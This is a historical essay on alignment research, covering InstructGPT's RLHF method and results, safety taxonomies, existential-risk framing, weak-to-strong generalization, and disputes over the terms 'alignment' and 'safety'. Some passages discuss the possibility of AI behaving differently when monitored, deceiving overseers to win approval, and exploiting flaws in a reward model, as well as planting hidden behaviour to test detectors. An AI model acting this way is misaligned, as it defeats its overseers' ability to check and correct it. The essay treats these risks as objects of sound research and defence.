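In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to do what people asked and called the result InstructGPT. The work builds directly on the earlier papers on human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues write in the methods section that they followed Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, listed first and second on the 2017 paper, also co-wrote this one, and Long Ouyang had co-written the 2020 paper on summaries.

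About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some of the prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons and is much faster than comparing each pair separately. OpenAI then trained the model to get high scores from the reward model. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the training covered tasks that people wanted to use the model for.

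People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behaviour. They also preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

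InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests. It produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to use respectful language, but more when instructed to use toxic language. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used about 1.6% as much computing as GPT-3's original training (60 petaflop/s-days compared with 3,640). Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, an argument companies could not have drawn from the papers on robots and Atari games.

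Ouyang and colleagues also measured what they called an "alignment tax". Training GPT-3 on human feedback made it worse at some public language tests, though mixing in some of its original training data recovered most of the loss. If a safer model performs worse, its developer has a reason to release the less safe one. The researchers worried that this incentive could leave highly capable future systems unaligned, but keeping the tax low also made for a better commercial product in 2022.

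### Superhuman systems in the preprint and the NeurIPS version

The March 2022 InstructGPT preprint discusses long-term risk near the end. Ouyang and colleagues concede that they are "not directly facing alignment problems that occur only when aligning superhuman systems", and cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. But they argue that work on existing models quickly shows which methods succeed. They add that several proposals for aligning superhuman systems use RLHF as a building block, and cite the 2018 preprints on amplification and debate.

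In the main text of the NeurIPS version, Ouyang and colleagues keep the argument about learning from existing models but mention neither superhuman systems nor those proposals. The reference list omits Bostrom's book and both preprints. In the broader impacts section, they do write that in the longer term "alignment failures could lead to more severe consequences", especially in safety-critical uses.

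Lack of space explains this better than caution does. The conference version also shortens the review of earlier research and moves a discussion of whose preferences the model follows to an appendix. The passage on superhuman systems may have been moved there too. Still, a reader of the main text could learn the method without learning of the concern that had led some of its developers to work on it.

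The word "misaligned" also came to describe everyday problems. Ouyang and colleagues apply it to GPT-3's training objective, because predicting the next word on a web page differs from following instructions "helpfully and safely". The harms named in their abstract are untruthful, toxic and unhelpful answers. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom and Russell when they wrote about misaligned objectives, but by 2022 examples of misalignment could come from people using a commercial product.

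### Why side-effect penalties were harder to carry over

As in the summarisation work, InstructGPT's training penalises the model for writing text too different from what its starting version would write. Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues had instead penalised an agent's side effects on its surroundings. InstructGPT's penalty does not prevent such side effects, because a chatbot can stay close to its usual way of writing and still advise someone to delete the wrong files.

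The side-effect penalties also compare each action with doing nothing, which is possible in a game that a computer can simulate. The effects of a chatbot's answer depend mostly on what the reader does with it, and no simulator covers that. This would help explain why the penalties did not transfer to language models, though the explanation is inferred from how the penalties work. They would better suit an agent that edits files or makes purchases, because such an agent can damage things directly.

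Researchers at the time also saw obstacles. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues scored twelve problems from 1 to 3 on three measures. They placed side effects under "unintended consequences".

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Hidden model functionality | 3 | 2 | 2 |
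| Proxy gaming | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Unintended consequences | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A neglectedness score of 3 meant that leading conferences consistently published few related papers. Adversarial robustness scored 1 because it was among the ten most researched topics at those conferences. A tractability score of 1 meant that even a large research effort would probably achieve little yet, perhaps because of conceptual obstacles or the need for much more advanced systems.

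Hendrycks and colleagues cite SafeLife, Turner and colleagues' penalty, and Shah and colleagues' method for inferring preferences from the state of a room. They also recommend more complex test environments and agents that prefer reversible actions. Their low score therefore reflects knowledge of the earlier work, but it is one group's judgement from 2021 and is not evidence of how the subject developed later.

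### Tying ordinary problems to existential risk

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was an update of *Concrete Problems*, which two of its authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had co-written. It divides safety into four areas:

- robustness, which covers attacks and rare events
- monitoring, which covers detecting misuse and discovering what a model can do
- alignment, which covers giving systems the right objectives and getting them to pursue those objectives safely
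- systemic safety, which covers the wider setting, for instance by using machine learning to defend computers against attack

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that the 2016 list concentrated on alignment and robustness, and that the new one widened the scope of safety. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate part of the division with the example of a wet floor. Systemic safety is like a fan that dries the floor faster, and monitoring is like a warning sign that keeps people away. Robustness is like a young adult's lower risk of being badly hurt in a fall, compared with an elderly person's.

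The paper also draws a technical connection between robustness and alignment. In RLHF, the model being trained is rewarded for finding answers that the reward model wrongly rates highly, much as an attacker looks for images that a classifier mislabels. A reward model therefore needs to withstand adversarial examples even if there is no human attacker. This was a stronger reason to study adversarial examples than the altered stop signs that Gilmer and colleagues had criticised. Hendrycks and colleagues cite that critique and likewise advise researchers not to concentrate on tiny changes to images.

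Research on monitoring could make deceptive AI easier to study. Hendrycks and colleagues describe simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" when monitored and behave differently afterwards. They suggest that a capable agent might learn something similar if deceiving people helped it win their approval. Researchers could prepare for this by planting hidden behaviour in a model and testing whether their tools detect it. This does not require a superintelligent system, but a tool that finds planted behaviour might miss behaviour that a model developed by itself.

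The paper's abstract and introduction refer to "long-term and long-tail risks", with examples such as the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, but do not mention existential risk. The stronger language is in an appendix, where a problem gets an importance score of 2 or 3 if progress on it would directly reduce the risk of "permanent catastrophes". This placement fits Hendrycks's later explanation that many academic readers would not have been receptive to a full discussion.

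A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, made the connection openly. They borrow a formula from safety engineering:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. The risk from a chemical plant falls if it uses safer chemicals, stands farther from houses, or gives workers protective clothing. In the same way, alignment makes an AI system less hazardous, monitoring reduces people's exposure, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Systemic safety can affect all three. In a longer version of the formula, Hendrycks and Mazeika divide by people's ability to cope with an accident, an ability that might be zero if they lost control of a powerful system.

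They also explain why small improvements in reliability would matter. If a system succeeds with probability *p*, its number of "nines" is

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*).

A 99% chance of avoiding a permanent catastrophe for a year is two nines of reliability, and 99.9% is three. If the risk stays constant, the average wait for the catastrophe is about 100 years with two nines and about 1,000 years with three. Most products eventually become reliable enough, but Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that another nine remains valuable when a single failure is final.

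Hendrycks and Mazeika use anomaly detection as their worked example. It identifies inputs or behaviour unlike anything in the training data, and a detector can already warn an operator or switch a system to a safe mode. They think it could also help to catch people using AI for weapons research and, in future, "possibly" AI deception. Detecting deception would be a long step from what existing detectors could do. A year earlier, *Unsolved Problems* had reported that detectors for large images could not reliably recognise random noise as unusual.

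Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that a paper need not connect its results directly to a particular disaster, because accidents in complex systems often have many indirect causes, including a poor safety culture and pressure to finish quickly. They are right about accidents, but if indirect effects count, researchers can claim that almost any work on reliability reduces existential risk. To guard against this, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether research improves the balance between safety and general capabilities, since a method that mainly makes systems more powerful could do more harm than good.

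The NeurIPS ML Safety workshop in 2022 used the same four areas. Its organisers believed it was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risks. They offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. These explanations had to engage with existing arguments about the risk.

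Authors in 2016 had reason to keep extinction off the first page, while those writing for this workshop in 2022 had a financial reason to discuss it. A passage on existential risk in a workshop paper therefore also doesn't reliably show why its author chose the subject.

### Superhuman models in an ICML abstract

Long-term concerns also became more visible in the main proceedings. Turner and Tadepalli warned of "enormous risks" in a NeurIPS abstract in 2022. Two years later, at ICML, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) stated in the second sentence of its abstract that "future superhuman models" would behave in ways too complex for people to evaluate reliably, and took this problem as its premise. Leike and Jeffrey Wu worked on both this paper and the InstructGPT paper, whose main text at NeurIPS had left the problem out.

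Burns and colleagues had no superhuman model to test, so they used a strong AI model in its place and a weak one in place of the human supervisor. The weak model labels examples, some of them incorrectly, and the strong model trains on those labels. If the strong model only copied its supervisor, it would repeat the mistakes, but Burns and colleagues found that strong models consistently did better than their weak supervisors.

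Suppose a weak supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 90% if trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 80% when trained on the supervisor's labels, it has recovered two thirds of the difference. In one set of experiments, a GPT-2-level supervisor provided the labels for training GPT-4, and an extra term in the training loss encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with those labels. On language tasks, the trained model performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5, a model between the two in ability.

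With simpler training, the strong models fell far short of their full abilities. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that RLHF might work poorly on superhuman models without further research. The experiment is only an analogy for human supervision, because a small model may make different mistakes from a person. The strong models also had no evident reason to mislead their supervisors, so the experiment did not test the case that people worried about deceptive alignment fear most.

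The argument was familiar, since the 2018 preprints on amplification and debate had started from the same limit on human judgement. A forum essay, *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, makes it more bluntly and insists that this is a machine learning problem on which researchers can do "real science" as models improve. Burns and colleagues gave ICML's reviewers experiments on language, chess and reward modelling, which the reviewers could judge even if they doubted that superhuman models would come soon. The abstract shows that an author no longer had to remove such language to publish at ICML, though a single abstract cannot show how common it became.

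### Disputes over "alignment" and "safety"

As these subjects grew, their names took on broader meanings. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, which he quotes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger described "AI alignment" as more popular than "AI safety" and more specific to existential risk. He has since heard a researcher say that they "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and comments that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

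Krueger attributes the change to language models. Researchers could see that GPT-3 could do many tasks but did not follow instructions, so getting it to follow them was a separate problem from making it more capable. Krueger recalls that the field had "dismissed as nonsense" the problems he and others worked on, then very quickly began treating them as central. But many researchers then used "alignment" for anything that got a language model to do what they wanted. Krueger uses the word only for what a system is trying to do, because a system can also fail through lack of skill.

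The newer meaning of "aligned" could be modest, as in the InstructGPT paper. Ouyang and colleagues call a model aligned if it is helpful, truthful and harmless. They say InstructGPT follows the preferences of a particular group, mainly their contractors and themselves, rather than "human values" in general. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Krueger worries that the looser word makes people feel safer than they should. When a company says that its model is aligned, Krueger writes, it means that the model seems aligned to its staff, who have no convincing way to check. The difference matters in a more recent disagreement over whether alignment is nearly solved. *No, alignment isn't solved*, published in Transformer, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because there was "no point" in more speculative work on alignment. David Dalrymple,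 a programme director at a British research agency, cut an estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer argues that some of the largest parts of the problem are far from solved.

The argument over the term "safety" has been about who belongs to the field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) gives three objections to tying the term closely to existential risk. Doing so may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons. It may lead the public to think that safety is only about extreme scenarios. And people who doubt those scenarios may resist safety measures they would otherwise support.

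The review searched two academic databases for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, and added papers found through the references of eleven influential works. Reading and sorting the 2,783 candidates left 383 papers. The largest group was about noise and outliers in data, and the next largest was about the lack of monitoring. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included work on corrigibility.

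This is good evidence that many peer-reviewed papers deal with the safety of present-day systems, but weaker evidence about the place of existential risk in the field. A search for "robust" will find work on noisy data, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their method leaves out forums and many preprints, where authors stated the long-term concern most openly.

Their examples also show how hard it is to infer from a paper's subject why it was written. They list work on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback under "lack of control enforcement", but the InstructGPT preprint cites Bostrom on superhuman systems. Their two examples for noise and outliers match papers that Hendrycks co-wrote on detecting unfamiliar inputs and on corrupted images. The papers can be useful for present-day systems whatever concerns motivated them, which supports the case for a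 broad field. But they do not show that existential concern was marginal to that field.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, also want a broad definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Bias, privacy and misinformation would then belong to AI safety as fully as loss of control. They argue that where the field's boundary is drawn influences who works together and which experts politicians consult.

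Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's alternative is to reconnect the field with the older practice of making aircraft, medicines and computer systems safe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini disagree, because they think treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering would also draw the boundary in the wrong place. They cite *Concrete Problems* as an early expression of their own view, although its definition covered only unintended harm, a limit that Raji and Dobbe had criticised.

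Krueger gives a reason to doubt that a broader name would reduce resistance. In “Alignment” and “Safety”, part one, he writes that the Trump administration and technology interests have linked "AI safety" to "wokeness" and used this to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He thinks early efforts to remove racial and gender bias from language models made the attack easier. Some organisations have since switched to the term "AI security". If he is right, critics of work on bias can turn against research on catastrophes because both have the same name, which is the reverse of the problem Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe.

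### Why some agendas grew faster

An acceptable framing alone cannot explain why preference learning grew more than side-effect research. NeurIPS accepted both, and the SafeLife paper was in some respects received more warmly than the first paper on human preferences, which one reviewer called a trivial extension of existing methods. Nor does it explain the timing, since reviewers accepted preference learning in 2017 but papers on RLHF surged only after 2021.

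Large language models are a better explanation for that surge. An agent can train on an Atari game's score, but a request for a short story or a polite email has no score, so a method that needs only human judgement is much more valuable for such requests. Ouyang and colleagues reported that about 57% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers asked for open-ended writing or ideas.

Other researchers had tried to make models follow instructions by training them on large collections of existing language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two such collections, T0 and FLAN, and compared each resulting model with a version trained only to imitate their contractors. People preferred InstructGPT to that version 73% of the time, the FLAN model 30% and the T0 model 27%. The test favoured InstructGPT because the prompts came from the same source as its training data, but it was also the test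 that mattered most to a company selling access to the model.

The effect of commercial value is hard to separate from the effect of these models' arrival, because the models made the method profitable. According to a critical essay in the online publication Reboot, alignment researchers are working less on human extinction than on "building a product that people will pay for". The InstructGPT paper partly supports this criticism, since it uses customers' prompts and compares costs. But the same people had worked on the method for years before it was profitable, using it to teach simulated robots to do backflips, so sales cannot explain why they began.

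Someone else might have developed RLHF for language models without any concern about advanced AI. By 2019 other researchers, whose work Ouyang and colleagues cite, had used human feedback to train translation and dialogue systems. The long-term motive therefore probably affected who developed the method and how soon, more than whether it was developed at all.

Adversarial examples were a popular subject in robustness research before chatbots were commercial products, so neither language models nor customers can explain the early growth of this work. Ease of measurement is a more likely cause. A researcher could take a standard set of images, fix the size of the permitted change and report how often a classifier failed. SafeLife also provided a score, but a reviewer had asked what that score would mean in a more realistic setting, and no commercial product depended on the behaviour it tested,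 which was leaving green cells undisturbed.

The effect of funding is the hardest to judge. Open Philanthropy supported the 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning, and later gave Hendrycks a fellowship while he was writing *Unsolved Problems*. The 2022 prizes were a direct attempt to change what authors wrote about. This funding may have mattered a great deal when the field was small, but most of the later growth in safety papers came from researchers outside the organisations known for safety work.

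The earlier framing more clearly affected how people labelled the successful work. The Berkeley group had defined value alignment so that it applied equally to a robot making coffee and to a machine more capable than any person. OpenAI could therefore describe teaching GPT-3 to follow customers' instructions as alignment research and cite the same line of papers. This brought many more people to the subject, but much of their work could succeed without addressing what would happen when nobody could tell whether a machine had followed its instructions.
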